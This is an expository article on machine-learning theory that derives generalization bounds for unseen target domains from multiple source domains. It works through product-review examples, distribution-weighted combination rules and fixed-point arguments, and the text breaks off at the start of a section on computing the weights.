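# Generalization bounds for unseen target domains from multiple training domains

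## Training domains, mixtures and unseen targets

Most theory about how well a machine-learning model will perform assumes that future examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Domain generalization drops that assumption. The model is trained on data from several distributions, called domains, and then has to work on another domain for which no data were available. A generalization bound for this problem is a proven upper limit on the model's error in the new domain. Every such bound depends on some assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains.

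Product reviews are the standard example, and much of the work on them goes back to *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007). The task is to predict from a review whether its writer liked the product. People praise a novel and a blender in different words ("well-written" suits only the novel), and Blitzer and colleagues considered it impractical to label reviews for every kind of product. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh) uses four Amazon categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods), each with 2,000 reviews labeled with the customer's rating from 1 to 5. If a shop has a decent predictor for each of these categories and then opens a fifth, travel, for which it has no ratings, what can it guarantee about the error on travel reviews?

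Without further assumptions, data from the training domains guarantee nothing about performance on an unseen target domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, illustrate this with hospitals. Large research centres build diagnostic tools from their own patients, and a rural clinic with little data would like to use them. If the populations at all the research centres are identical, and the rural population differs markedly from them, adding more centres does not help. Source data can rule out predictors that do badly on some source, but they give no reason to prefer one of the remaining predictors to another on an unsampled population. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, reach the same conclusion by observing that, for any fixed predictor, one can construct a distribution on which it does badly.

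Every bound needs an assumption that links the training domains to the new one. The assumption with the longest theoretical history is that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, or close to one. Another is that all the domains are random draws from a single distribution over distributions (a meta-distribution), as in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025).

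### Domains, risk and mixtures

An input x is what the model receives, here the text of a review, and a label y is the answer it should give, here the rating. A predictor h is a function from inputs to answers. A loss function L(h(x), y) measures how wrong a prediction is. Under the absolute loss |h(x) − y|, for example, predicting four stars for a two-star review gives a loss of 2.

A domain D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). It is not a dataset: the 2,000 book reviews are a sample from the book domain, which also gives probability to all the book reviews nobody has collected. The risk of a predictor on a domain is its expected loss there:

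R_D(h) = Σ_(x,y) D(x, y) L(h(x), y)

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The model trains on data from the source domains D_1, …, D_k and must then perform on the target domain D_T. R_i(h) and R_T(h) are the risks of h on source i and on the target.

Some papers define a domain slightly differently. Mansour and colleagues treat it as a distribution over inputs alone, with a single function f that gives the correct label in every domain. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, switched to distributions over inputs and labels together, which also covers data where one input can carry several labels. The difference matters less under shared labelling, the assumption that the correct label given the input, or its distribution, is the same in every domain. Most papers call this covariate shift, since only the input distribution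 changes. The assumption is plausible for many image tasks because, as Hoffman and colleagues note, a picture of a dog shows a dog whichever collection it is in. It is less plausible for text, since a phrase like "Put me straight to sleep" is a complaint in a film review but praise in a mattress review.

A mixture of the training domains D_1, …, D_k is a distribution Σ_i λ_i D_i, where the weights λ_i are non-negative and sum to one. Sampling from it means choosing domain i with probability λ_i, then drawing an example from D_i. The convex hull of the training domains is the set of all such mixtures. With two training domains it is the line segment joining them, and with three it is usually a triangle. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a shop that has accurate predictors for reviews of televisions, laptops and CD players, and wants one for reviews of electronics in general. The shop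 can model this target domain as a mixture of the three training domains.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. The training support of several sources is the union of their supports. A mixture of the sources cannot produce an input outside that union, because each input it produces comes from one of the sources.

The convex hull of a set of distributions differs from what much of machine learning calls "the convex hull of the training set". The latter is a geometric hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples when each is treated as a point in space. Averaging points creates new inputs, some of them absurd. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of two patient records, one male and one female, whose average is a patient who is 50% each, and therefore considers only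 averages that make sense. Mixing the two patients' populations creates no new inputs, only a population that includes both men and women.

Test data can also lie outside the geometric hull of the training examples even when its distribution lies inside the hull of the training distributions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the geometric hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. Applied directly to d = 100, this formula gives about 11 trillion examples. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie outside the geometric hull of the training images, at an average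 distance of 10% of the hull's diameter. Yet the designers of such a benchmark intend training and test images to follow one distribution, which makes the target a trivial mixture of the sources. A new photograph's position outside the geometric hull therefore doesn't show whether a mixture guarantee still applies. From here on, "hull" means the hull of distributions.

### What the learner has

Three settings share most of this vocabulary, and they differ in what the learner can work with.

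In multiple-source adaptation, as Mansour and colleagues set it up, the learner gets each source's input distribution D_i(x) and a trained predictor h_i whose risk on that source is at most some small ε. It gets no labelled examples and only has to combine the predictors. The input distributions contain no information about labels, and in practice engineers estimate them from unlabelled data.

The restriction to trained models, without their training data, had practical origins. In large-vocabulary speech recognition, the recordings used to train a model could fill hundreds of gigabytes, and often they were no longer available when someone wanted to combine models. The models took up orders of magnitude less space. Hoffman and colleagues add privacy as a reason, which also applies to hospitals. Even where the raw data can be pooled, pooling it in the right proportions requires knowing the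 target's mixture weights.

In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from every source domain and can train any model on it, but has no data from the target. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a model that trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs. The definition has changed little since then. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) repeats it and adds that sources and target must share some latent structure, or there would be no basis for transfer.

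Domain adaptation gives the learner data from the target during training, often without labels. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025) and Wang and colleagues both use this access to distinguish adaptation from generalization. Despite its name, multiple-source adaptation in its hard form counts as generalization, because its learner knows nothing about the target. An engineer who has unlabelled target inputs can estimate their distance from the sources and use that estimate in the bound, but without such inputs the distance remains an unknown term. Collecting target data is not always possible either. Albuquerque and colleagues give the example of a speech recognition service, which cannot retrain for every new speaker.

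*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes "domain generalization", where the training and test domains are disjoint, from "subpopulation shift", where the same domains appear in both but in different proportions. Subpopulation shift is the mixture case. In domain generalization, the new test domain may lie inside or outside the hull.

### The risk of a fixed predictor on a mixture

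When the target is a mixture, its risk follows from the source risks by a short calculation. Let D_T(x, y) = Σ_i λ_i D_i(x, y), and fix any predictor h. Then

R_T(h) = Σ_(x,y) D_T(x, y) L(h(x), y)

= Σ_(x,y) Σ_i λ_i D_i(x, y) L(h(x), y)

= Σ_i λ_i Σ_(x,y) D_i(x, y) L(h(x), y)

= Σ_i λ_i R_i(h).

The first step writes out the definition of risk, the second substitutes the mixture, and the third swaps the order of the sums. The target risk is therefore exactly the λ-weighted average of the source risks. This holds because the risk is linear in P(x, y), as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) notes. The argument does not depend on the shape of the loss or on how h was trained.

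In one of the *WILDS* tasks, a model that classifies land use from satellite images has an accuracy of 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. We can calculate its expected accuracy on a test set drawn half from each region without a new experiment. It is the average of the two, about 44%, provided the distribution of images within each region stays the same.

The identity requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels to be a mixture of the training domains, not just the distribution of inputs. Suppose the text of travel reviews is distributed like an even mixture of book and kitchen reviews, but travellers give one star less for the same text. The prediction from the identity can then be off by as much as a star, even though the inputs are a perfect mixture. This problem does not arise under shared labelling, where the label given the input follows the same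 distribution in every domain, because a mixture of inputs is then also a mixture of input–label pairs.

The other condition is that h stays the same in every term. The identity then implies that h does no worse on any mixture than on its worst source, and someone with labelled data from all the sources can estimate that worst-source risk. In multiple-source adaptation, however, the learner knows only how well each h_i does on its own source. It can't compute the weighted average for the book predictor, for example, without knowing that predictor's risk on kitchen reviews.

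### A running example with three inputs

A small example illustrates these quantities. It adapts one from Mansour and colleagues in which each of two sources puts all its probability on a single input. In this version, the sources overlap slightly, and a third input has zero probability under both.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source D1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Source D2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct label f | 1 | 0 | never observed |
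| Predictor h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One can read a, b and c as three kinds of review, labelled 1 if the customer is happy and 0 if not. The domains share this labelling, and the loss is the absolute loss. On the training support, h1 is wrong only on b, so its risk is 0.1 on D1 and 0.9 on D2. h2 is wrong only on a, so its risk is 0.9 on D1 and 0.1 on D2. Each predictor therefore achieves its ε of 0.1 on its own source but is nearly useless on the other.

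**A target in the hull.** Giving D1 weight λ and D2 weight 1 − λ puts probability 0.1 + 0.8λ on a and the rest on b. The hull therefore consists of the distributions that give nothing to c and between 0.1 and 0.9 to a. On the even mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 0), h1 and h2 each have risk 0.5, both by counting mistakes directly and by the identity, which gives half of 0.1 plus half of 0.9. So two predictors that each have risk 0.1 on their own source do no better than random guessing on a target in the middle of the hull. A predictor that answered 1 on a and 0 on b would have zero risk on both sources, and hence on every mixture of them. The distribution-weighted combination is meant to approximate that predictor using only h1, h2 and the two densities. It weights each source predictor at x in proportion to its source's density there.

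**Outside the hull, within the support.** The target (0, 1, 0) contains only b, which both sources produce, but no mixture of the sources equals it because every mixture puts probability at least 0.1 on a. On this target h1 has risk 1, which exceeds its worst-source risk of 0.9, so the worst-source risk is no longer an upper bound. The target risk is still a weighted average of the source risks if negative weights are allowed, since (0, 1, 0) is −1/8 of D1 plus 9/8 of D2, and −1/8 × 0.1 + 9/8 × 0.9 = 1. *Risk Extrapolation* builds a training method on such combinations. Every target on a and b alone can be written this way, because all distributions on two inputs lie on the line through D1 and D2. With thousands of inputs and a handful of sources, most targets within the support cannot be written as a weighted combination of the sources, even with negative weights.

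A target can be outside the hull of the sources even when the training data cover every part of it. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh built two sources from four bell-shaped clusters of points. Each source contained three clusters in equal parts, and the sources shared two of them. The target contained all four clusters equally. Any mixture of the sources gives the two shared clusters two-thirds of the probability, but the target gives them half, so it is outside the hull. The same paper has an example with reviews, in which one source combined electronics, kitchen and DVDs, the other combined electronics, kitchen and books, and the target held all four categories in equal shares.

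**Outside the support.** Now let the target be (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The risk of h1 is 0.45 if f(c) = 1 and 0.55 if f(c) = 0, and no amount of data from D1 and D2 is enough to determine which case holds. Even a predictor that is perfect on a and b has to guess on c, so its risk is either 0 or 0.1. The gap between the two cases grows as the target puts more mass on c.

The category's name does not show where travel reviews would fall relative to the training domains. Searching the training set for matching reviews does not show it either, since 2,000 reviews are a tiny part of what a category could produce. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that a more diverse set of training domains makes an unseen one more likely to lie in their hull, which is a reason to collect more categories as well as more reviews. The answer also depends on how the engineer represents a review. In their first experiments,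 Mansour and colleagues kept only words that occurred at least five times in every category, about 4,000 of them. This encoding drops any word peculiar to travel, so a review that would have been outside the training support can become an input the sources do produce. However, two reviews that differ only in the discarded words also become the same input, and if their ratings differ, shared labelling may no longer hold.

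## Combining predictors in proportion to source densities

The simplest way to combine several source predictors is to average their predictions with fixed weights, for example 60% from the book predictor and 40% from the kitchen predictor on every review. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour and colleagues proved that such averages can fail badly even when every source predictor is perfect on its own source. They also found a rule that avoids this failure by giving each source predictor more weight on the inputs that its source is more likely to produce. With the right parameters, the combined predictor's loss on every mixture of the sources is at most slightly above ε, the loss that each source predictor achieves on its own source.

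### Why fixed weights fail

The counterexample is the original version of the running example, in which the sources do not overlap: D1 always produces the input a, and D2 always produces b. The labels are the same (1 at a, 0 at b), so h1, which always answers 1, and h2, which always answers 0, each have zero risk on their own source. A fixed-weight average that gives h1 weight z and h2 weight 1 − z answers z on both inputs. It is off by 1 − z at a and by z at b, and on the even mixture its expected absolute loss is

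½(1 − z) + ½z = ½,

whatever z is. Choosing the weights more cleverly can't help, because the average gives h1 as much influence on b, which its source never produces, as on a.

Other losses have the same problem. Hoffman and colleagues show that under the squared loss, every fixed-weight average has a loss of at least 1/4 on the even mixture. For the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label), they take k sources, each with its own single input and label, and let h_i be certain of label i. A fixed-weight average then gives the correct label on source i a probability of only z_i. At least one of the k weights is 1/k or less, so the loss on that source is at least log k. This bound grows with the number of sources, even though each predictor has zero loss on its own source.

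### The distribution-weighted rule

The distribution-weighted combination with parameter z, where the z_i are non-negative and sum to one, is

h_z(x) = Σ_i [ z_i D_i(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x) ] h_i(x).

The combined predictor is still a weighted average of the source predictors' outputs, but the weights now depend on x. If the target draws from source i with probability z_i, then by Bayes' rule the weight on h_i is the probability that x came from source i. A review that mentions blades and a jug is far more probable among kitchen reviews than among book reviews, so its predicted rating comes mostly from the kitchen predictor.

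In the two-point example, the rule puts all the weight on h1 at a and on h2 at b for any positive z1 and z2, and its loss is zero. In the running example, where the sources overlap, z = (½, ½) gives h1 a weight of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 at a and 0.1 at b. Since h1 outputs 1 and h2 outputs 0, the rule outputs 0.9 at a and 0.1 at b. It is off by 0.1 on both inputs, so its loss is 0.1 on every mixture of D1 and D2. On the even mixture, either predictor alone has a loss of 0.5.

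### When the mixture weights are known

Suppose first that the learner knows the weights λ with which the target mixes the sources, and sets z = λ. The rule's loss on the target is then at most ε. The proof needs only that the loss is convex in the prediction, which means that the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the same weighted average of their losses. The denominator in the rule is now D_T(x) itself, so at each input x

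D_T(x) L(h_λ(x), f(x)) ≤ D_T(x) Σ_i [ λ_i D_i(x) / D_T(x) ] L(h_i(x), f(x))

= Σ_i λ_i D_i(x) L(h_i(x), f(x)).

Summing over x gives

R_T(h_λ) ≤ Σ_i λ_i R_i(h_i) ≤ ε.

After the cancellation, each h_i appears only with its own D_i, the only distribution on which the learner knows how well h_i performs. The same argument for a fixed-weight average gives the bound Σ_i z_i R_T(h_i), which contains the book predictor's risk on the whole target, including kitchen reviews. The learner cannot control that risk.

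The rule can perform much worse when λ is unknown. Suppose an engineer in the running example expects 90% of reviews to come from D1 and sets z = (0.9, 0.1). The rule then outputs 0.988 at a and 0.5 at b. Its loss is 0.1 on the expected mixture, but about 0.45 if all the reviews come from D2.

### Equal weights

A learner who does not know λ can set every z_i to 1/k. Mansour and colleagues state that this guarantees a loss of at most kε on every mixture. They leave out the proof, but it follows from a more general theorem in their later paper on the Rényi divergence. The equal-weight rule gives h_i the weight D_i(x) / Σ_j D_j(x). No mixture weight exceeds 1, so D_T(x) ≤ Σ_j D_j(x) for every mixture, and the target probability of x times the weight on h_i is at most D_i(x). Convexity then gives

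R_T(h_u) ≤ Σ_i Σ_x D_i(x) L(h_i(x), f(x)) = Σ_i R_i(h_i) ≤ kε.

With four product categories, the bound on the loss is four times as large as when the mixture is known. For some problems the loss does grow in proportion to kε, and with two sources it can reach 2ε − ε².

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Source D1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source D2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correct label f | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor h1 | 0.1 | any value |
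| Predictor h2 | 1 | 0 |

Each predictor has a loss of 0.1 on its own source. At a, the equal-weight rule gives h1 a weight of 1/1.1 and h2 a weight of 0.1/1.1, so it predicts 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Its loss on D1 is therefore about 0.18, nearly twice ε, while its loss on D2 is only 0.018. The predictor h2 is badly wrong at a, which adds little to the loss on D2, where a is rare, but much more to the loss on D1, where every point is a. Moving weight from D2 to D1 fixes this, and the general proof shows that suitable weights always exist.

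### One set of weights for every mixture

Mansour and colleagues first describe the problem as a zero-sum game. Nature picks a source D_i, the learner picks a rule h_z, and the learner's loss is R_i(h_z). If Nature picks sources at random with known probabilities μ, the learner can answer with h_μ, and by the known-mixture result its expected loss is at most ε. The minimax theorem then implies that the learner has a single randomised strategy with expected loss at most ε against every μ, without knowing μ in advance. Because the learner has infinitely many rules, the proof restricts the choice to a fine grid, which adds an arbitrarily small δ to the bound.

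The result is a list of rules h_z1, …, h_zm with probabilities α_1, …, α_m. Because the loss is convex, averaging the rules' predictions with these weights gives a loss no higher than the expected loss of drawing one rule at random, so the predictor Σ_j α_j h_zj has a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture. This solves the problem, but with an average of several distribution-weighted rules. Mansour and colleagues needed a different tool to show that a single rule is enough, because the loss of h_z is not convex in z.

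The first step is to smooth the rule. As defined above, h_z can jump when a weight reaches zero. In the two-point example h_z(b) equals h2(b) for every positive z2, however small, but at z2 = 0 the formula becomes 0/0. Adding a small multiple η of the uniform distribution U over inputs removes the jump:

h_z^η(x) = Σ_i [ (z_i D_i(x) + ηU(x)/k) / (Σ_j z_j D_j(x) + ηU(x)) ] h_i(x).

The denominator is now always positive, so the loss on each source changes continuously with z. On an input that no source produces, such as c in the running example, the smoothed rule outputs the plain average of the source predictors, and the theorem does not guarantee that this average is accurate.

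Next, write L_i for the loss of h_z^η on source i, and γ = Σ_j z_j L_j for the weighted average of these losses. Choose a small η′ > 0 and consider the map that replaces each weight z_i by

φ(z)_i = (z_i L_i + η′/k) / (γ + η′).

The new weights are positive and sum to one. Apart from the small η′ terms, the map raises the weight of sources on which the current rule does worse than average and lowers the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The set of all weight vectors is compact and convex (a line segment for two sources, a triangle for three), so some z satisfies φ(z) = z. For this z,

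z_i (γ + η′) = z_i L_i + η′/k.

If z_i were zero, the left side would be zero and the right side positive, so no weight is zero. Dividing by z_i gives

L_i = γ + η′ − η′/(k z_i) ≤ γ + η′.

Sources with substantial weight therefore have almost the same loss. A source with a tiny weight may have a much lower loss, but no source has a loss more than η′ above the average. In the running example, z = (½, ½) is a fixed point, with a loss of 0.1 on both sources. In the table above, no weights make the two losses equal, because the loss on D1 is always ten times the loss on D2. With η′ = 0.001, and ignoring the uniform term, the fixed point gives D2 a weight of about 0.0055, and the losses are about 0.1005 on D1 and 0.010 on D2.

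It remains to show that γ is small. By the identity for fixed predictors, γ is the loss of h_z^η on the mixture D_z = Σ_i z_i D_i, whose weights are the rule's own parameters. This is the known-mixture case again, and the convexity argument bounds the loss by ε. The uniform term adds at most ηM, where M is the largest possible loss. So each source loss is at most ε + ηM + η′. The rule is now a fixed predictor, and its loss on any mixture is the weighted average of its source losses, which gives

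R_λ(h_z^η) ≤ ε + ηM + η′ for every λ.

Setting η = δ/(2M) and η′ = δ/2 turns the right side into ε + δ.

Brouwer's theorem alone is not enough to produce a good predictor. Mansour and colleagues point out that the equalising step works just as well for fixed-weight averages, because it uses only continuity. In the two-point example, a fixed-weight average has loss 1 − z on D1 and z on D2. Setting z = ½ equalises the losses, but both are then ½. The distribution-weighted rule does better because convexity keeps its loss on its own mixture near ε.

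The proof shows that good weights exist but gives no practical way to find them. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, note that finding the weights under the 2008 theory requires solving a difficult fixed-point problem, which they turn into an optimisation problem.

### When the labelling is not known either

The fixed point depends on the losses L_i, which depend on the correct labels. An engineer can estimate these losses using labelled examples from each source. In the original setting, however, the learner has no labels, only a guarantee that each h_i has a loss of at most ε on D_i. Many labellings may be consistent with that guarantee, and weights that work for one may not work for another.

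The table above shows the difficulty. The true label at a was 0, but labels of 0.2 at a and 0 at b are also consistent with ε = 0.1, because they give h1 a loss of 0.1 on D1 and h2 a loss of 0.08 on D2. With weights z = (4/9, 5/9), the rule outputs exactly 0.2 at a and 0 at b. If the correct label at a is 0.2, its loss is 0 on every mixture, but if the correct label is 0, its loss on D1 is 0.2.

Mansour and colleagues show that the harm is at most 2ε. Let f and f′ be two labellings consistent with the sources, and take any mixture with weights λ. The known-mixture theorem holds for every consistent labelling, so h_λ is within ε of both f and f′ in expected loss on that mixture. If the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, f and f′ are then at most 2ε apart, and a rule with a loss of at most ε + δ under f has a loss of at most 3ε + δ under f′. The learner can therefore pick any consistent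 labelling, find good weights for it, and be guaranteed a loss of at most 3ε + δ under all the others.

The paper reports an unsuccessful attempt to prove a bound close to ε here. For two sources, 3ε is weaker than what equal weights guarantee, since the kε bound also holds for every consistent labelling and equals 2ε when k = 2. The 3ε bound is better when there are four or more sources. In some problems neither penalty arises. In the running example, the source losses require h1 to be almost right on D1 and h2 to be almost right on D2, and only the true labelling, 1 at a and 0 at b, allows both.

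### What the guarantee requires

The convexity assumption holds for the absolute, squared and cross-entropy losses. A classifier's error rate needs an extra step, because the combined rule can output 0.9 when the only labels are 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest label at most doubles the bound, since a rounded output can be wrong only if the absolute loss was at least ½. Alternatively, one can use the weights as probabilities and draw a single source predictor for each input. If the source predictors output only 0 or 1, the expected error rate equals the absolute loss of the weighted average, and the bound stays at ε + δ. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025) also sends each input to one model, and treats the choice of that model as a multiple-source adaptation problem with a guarantee for any mixture of the source domains.

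The known-mixture and equal-weight results don't use the bound M on the loss, and the fixed-point proof uses it only to limit the effect of the uniform term. The 2017 paper by Hoffman and colleagues therefore assumes only that the source predictors' average loss on uniformly drawn inputs is bounded. The cross-entropy loss can violate even this assumption, because it is infinite wherever a predictor gives the correct label zero probability. Predictors that give every label a nonzero probability avoid this problem.

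A more demanding assumption is that the learner knows the source densities, since in practice it has only estimates. In their paper on the Rényi divergence, Mansour and colleagues bound how much errors in these estimates can increase the loss. The simplest case of their result uses the largest ratio between estimated and true probabilities. Suppose every estimate is within a factor of 1.2 of the true probability, in both directions. If a source predictor's loss on its true source is at most ε, its loss on the estimated source is at most 1.2ε. The fixed-point theorem applies to mixtures of the estimated sources, and moving from those to a mixture of the true sources multiplies the bound by 1.2 again, giving about 1.44ε.

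For text, a factor of 1.2 is optimistic. Mansour and colleagues estimated a review's probability with a language model that multiplies the probabilities of its words, so small errors compound. If each word's probability is 1% too high, the estimate for a 100-word review is 2.7 times too high. The 2017 paper also requires that each estimated source give positive probability only to inputs that the true source can produce, and it lists kernel density estimation among the methods that satisfy this. But a kernel estimate with Gaussian kernels is positive everywhere, so it violates the condition and makes the divergence in the bound infinite unless the true density is also positive everywhere.

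The ratio bound is pessimistic about errors that the sources' density estimates have in common. These errors do no harm, because multiplying all the densities at x by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact by training a classifier on unlabelled inputs to estimate the probability that x came from source i. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to D_i(x) times the share of source i in the data, divided by a total that is the same for all sources and cancels. The classifier therefore gives the same family of rules, up to a rescaling of z, without estimating any source's density. In the running example, it would be enough to learn that a is nine times as likely under D1 as under D2. The classifier also learns from the pooled inputs of all the sources, whereas a separate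 density estimate uses the inputs of only one.

No choice of weights can replace the assumption that the sources share the same labelling. Suppose both sources always produce the same review, but customers in the first rate it 1 and customers in the second rate it 0. Let h1 predict 1 and h2 predict 0, so that each is perfect on its own source. Any single prediction v is off by 1 − v on the first source and by v on the second, so one of the losses is at least ½. The same limit applies to every rule that sees only the input, because the input is identical in both sources.

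Small disagreements between labellings are less harmful. In the Rényi paper, Mansour and colleagues give each source its own labelling f_i and assume that, on the target's inputs, each f_i has an expected loss of at most δ relative to the target's labelling f. For a known mixture, and for a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality and is convex in both arguments, the loss of h_λ is at most ε + kδ. This is because, when the labellings f_i are combined with the same input-dependent weights as the predictors, the combined predictor is within ε of the combined labelling, which is within kδ of f. If travellers' ratings differ from those of each of four source categories by 0.1 stars on average, the bound is ε + 0.4. For a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor β, both terms are multiplied by β.

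Only the last step of the fixed-point proof assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources. That step turns bounds on the source losses into a bound on the loss for every mixture. For other targets, the bound grows with the Rényi divergence between the target and the nearest mixture.

### Noisy labels and labels that differ between sources

Real customers can write the same few words and give different numbers of stars. Hoffman and colleagues allow for this by using joint distributions D_i(x, y). Their theory covers a regression model, in which a predictor outputs a number for each input, and a probability model, in which it outputs a probability h(x, y) for each label y. In the probability model, the loss depends on the probability given to the label that occurs, as in cross-entropy loss.

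Under shared labelling, the proof for regression hardly changes. The sums now run over pairs (x, y), and the convexity step produces terms of the form

D_z(x, y) · z_i D_i(x) / D_z(x) = z_i D_i(x) D_z(y | x).

Because the sources share D(y | x), D_z(y | x) equals D_i(y | x). The right side is therefore z_i D_i(x, y), and h_i again appears only with its own source. The guarantee is still ε + δ, but ε now includes the noise. If the ratings for identical texts have a variance of 0.5, no predictor, including the combination, can have an expected squared loss below 0.5.

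For labels that differ between domains, the regression proof uses a relabelling. Let D_{i,T}(x, y) = D_i(x) D_T(y | x) be source i with its own inputs but the target's labels. The relabelled sources share one labelling, so the previous theorem applies to them, with ε replaced by a bound on how badly each h_i does on its relabelled source. That bound is

ε_T = max_i [ E_{x∼D_i} d_α(D_T(·|x) ‖ D_i(·|x))^(α−1) ]^(1/α) ε^((α−1)/α) M^(1/α),

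where α is any number above 1 and

d_α(P ‖ Q) = [ Σ_y P(y)^α / Q(y)^(α−1) ]^(1/(α−1))

is the exponential of the Rényi divergence. It equals 1 when P and Q are the same and grows as P gives more probability than Q to some labels. If the target's inputs are distributed like a mixture of the sources' inputs, the rule's loss is at most ε_T + δ.

The formula becomes simpler as α goes to infinity, where ε_T is ε times the largest ratio D_T(y | x) / D_i(y | x). If travellers never give a rating more than 1.5 times as often as the customers of some source category would for the same text, the loss is at most 1.5ε + δ. But the ratio is infinite if the target gives an input some label that a source never gives it. For example, if labels are deterministic and travellers always give one star less, the divergence is infinite for every α and the bound is vacuous. The ε + kδ result remains informative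 because it depends on how far apart the labels are rather than how probable they are.

The weights z in this theorem depend on the target's labelling, because the fixed point equalises losses on the relabelled sources. Hoffman and colleagues make this explicit in the conference version, where they assume for the regression bound that all possible targets share the same label distribution given the input, even if it differs from the sources'. A second theorem drops this assumption by fixing a reference labelling Q(y | x) in advance and finding the weights for it. The bound depends on how far Q is from each source's labelling, and on how far the target is from the mixtures of sources relabelled by Q. It is useful only if a single labelling is close to those of all the sources.

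### Why the probability model needs joint densities

For the probability model, the guarantee is at first sight much stronger. The loss is at most ε + δ on every mixture of the joint distributions, even if the sources label the same inputs differently. The rule behind it weights the predictors by joint densities:

h_z(x, y) = Σ_i [ z_i D_i(x, y) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x, y) ] h_i(x, y),

with a uniform term added as before. The convexity proof requires this form. The expected loss is a sum over pairs in which the pair (x, y) has probability D_z(x, y). To leave each h_i with only its own source, the weight at (x, y) must have D_z(x, y) as its denominator and z_i D_i(x, y) as its numerator. Weights that depend on x alone achieve this only under shared labelling. In effect, the rule treats the whole pair as the input, so there is no longer any labelling for the sources to disagree about.

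This is a demanding requirement, because anyone who knew D_i(x, y) exactly could compute the label probabilities D_i(y | x) directly and would not need h_i. The 2017 paper's partial answer is that an estimated joint density may be a poor predictor but could still be good enough to weight the trained predictors. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2022), in *Multiple-source adaptation theory and algorithms – addendum*, extended the probability-model guarantees to estimated densities. Under shared labelling, D(y | x) is a common factor that cancels, so the input densities D_i(x) are sufficient, as Cortes and colleagues point out.

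When the labels differ, the joint-density rule may not output probabilities. In the earlier example, two sources always produce the same review, with label 1 in the first and label 0 in the second. If each predictor assigns probability 1 to its own source's label, the rule outputs 1 for both labels. At the pair (review, 1), only the first source has positive density, so the rule copies h1, and at (review, 0) it copies h2. Its cross-entropy loss is then zero on both sources, but its output can't be used to decide between the labels.

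Rescaling the output to sum to one gives each label a probability of ½ and a loss of log 2. More generally, Hoffman and colleagues report that when k sources do not share a labelling, the rescaled rule can incur a loss of log k, the same as a fixed-weight average. They prove a bound of ε + δ for the rescaled rule when the sources share a labelling and every source gives each pair (x, y) at least some fixed fraction of its probability under the uniform distribution. For sources with different labels, they recommend weighting by the input densities alone. This rule always outputs proper probabilities, and its guarantee has the same form as the regression one, with ε_T in place of ε. Usable predictions therefore require the labellings to be close in the probability model too.

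A related constraint applies when the combined models generate text instead of labelling it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) combine k models, each trained to approximate the distribution of one source. Model i has a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio between true and modelled probabilities) of ε_i from source i. For sources with disjoint supports, they prove that any fixed-weight average of the models has a divergence of at least log Σ_i exp(ε_i) on at least one source. If model i has weight z_i, the average assigns the inputs of source i only z_i times the probability that model i does, which adds −log z_i to the divergence. The weights sum to 1, so they can't all be large.

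They then use Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's to set-valued maps, to prove that a robust combination with input-dependent weights exists. Their bound for it starts from the same logarithm and subtracts one term for overlap between the models and another for the diversity of the target mixture. With disjoint sources and k equally accurate models, the bound is ε if the target is an even mixture of the sources, but it is again ε + log k if the target is a single source, because the diversity term is then zero. Even with perfect models, no choice of weights could avoid the log k. The combined model is one distribution and must divide a total probability of 1 among k separate supports, so some source receives at most 1/k of it. A predictor of labels doesn't have this limit because its probabilities only have to sum to one for each input separately.

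## Computing the weights, from image classifiers to language models

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that good weights z exist for the distribution-weighted combination, but applying the theorem's map repeatedly from some starting weights can fail to find them. In the running example under the squared loss, equal weights are again a fixed point, with a loss of 0.01 on both sources. If we start nearby, with a weight of 0.51 on D1, and ignore the small η terms, applying the map once gives 0.481 and applying it again gives 0.535, so each step overshoots 0.5 by more than the last. Brouwer's theorem requires only that the map be continuous, which doesn't guarantee that repeated application converges. Trying every point on a fine grid works for two or three sources, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of sources.

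### An optimisation problem with a known answer

At the fixed point, no source has a loss much above the weighted average of the source losses. Hoffman and colleagues therefore look for the weights that make the largest excess over that average as small as possible:

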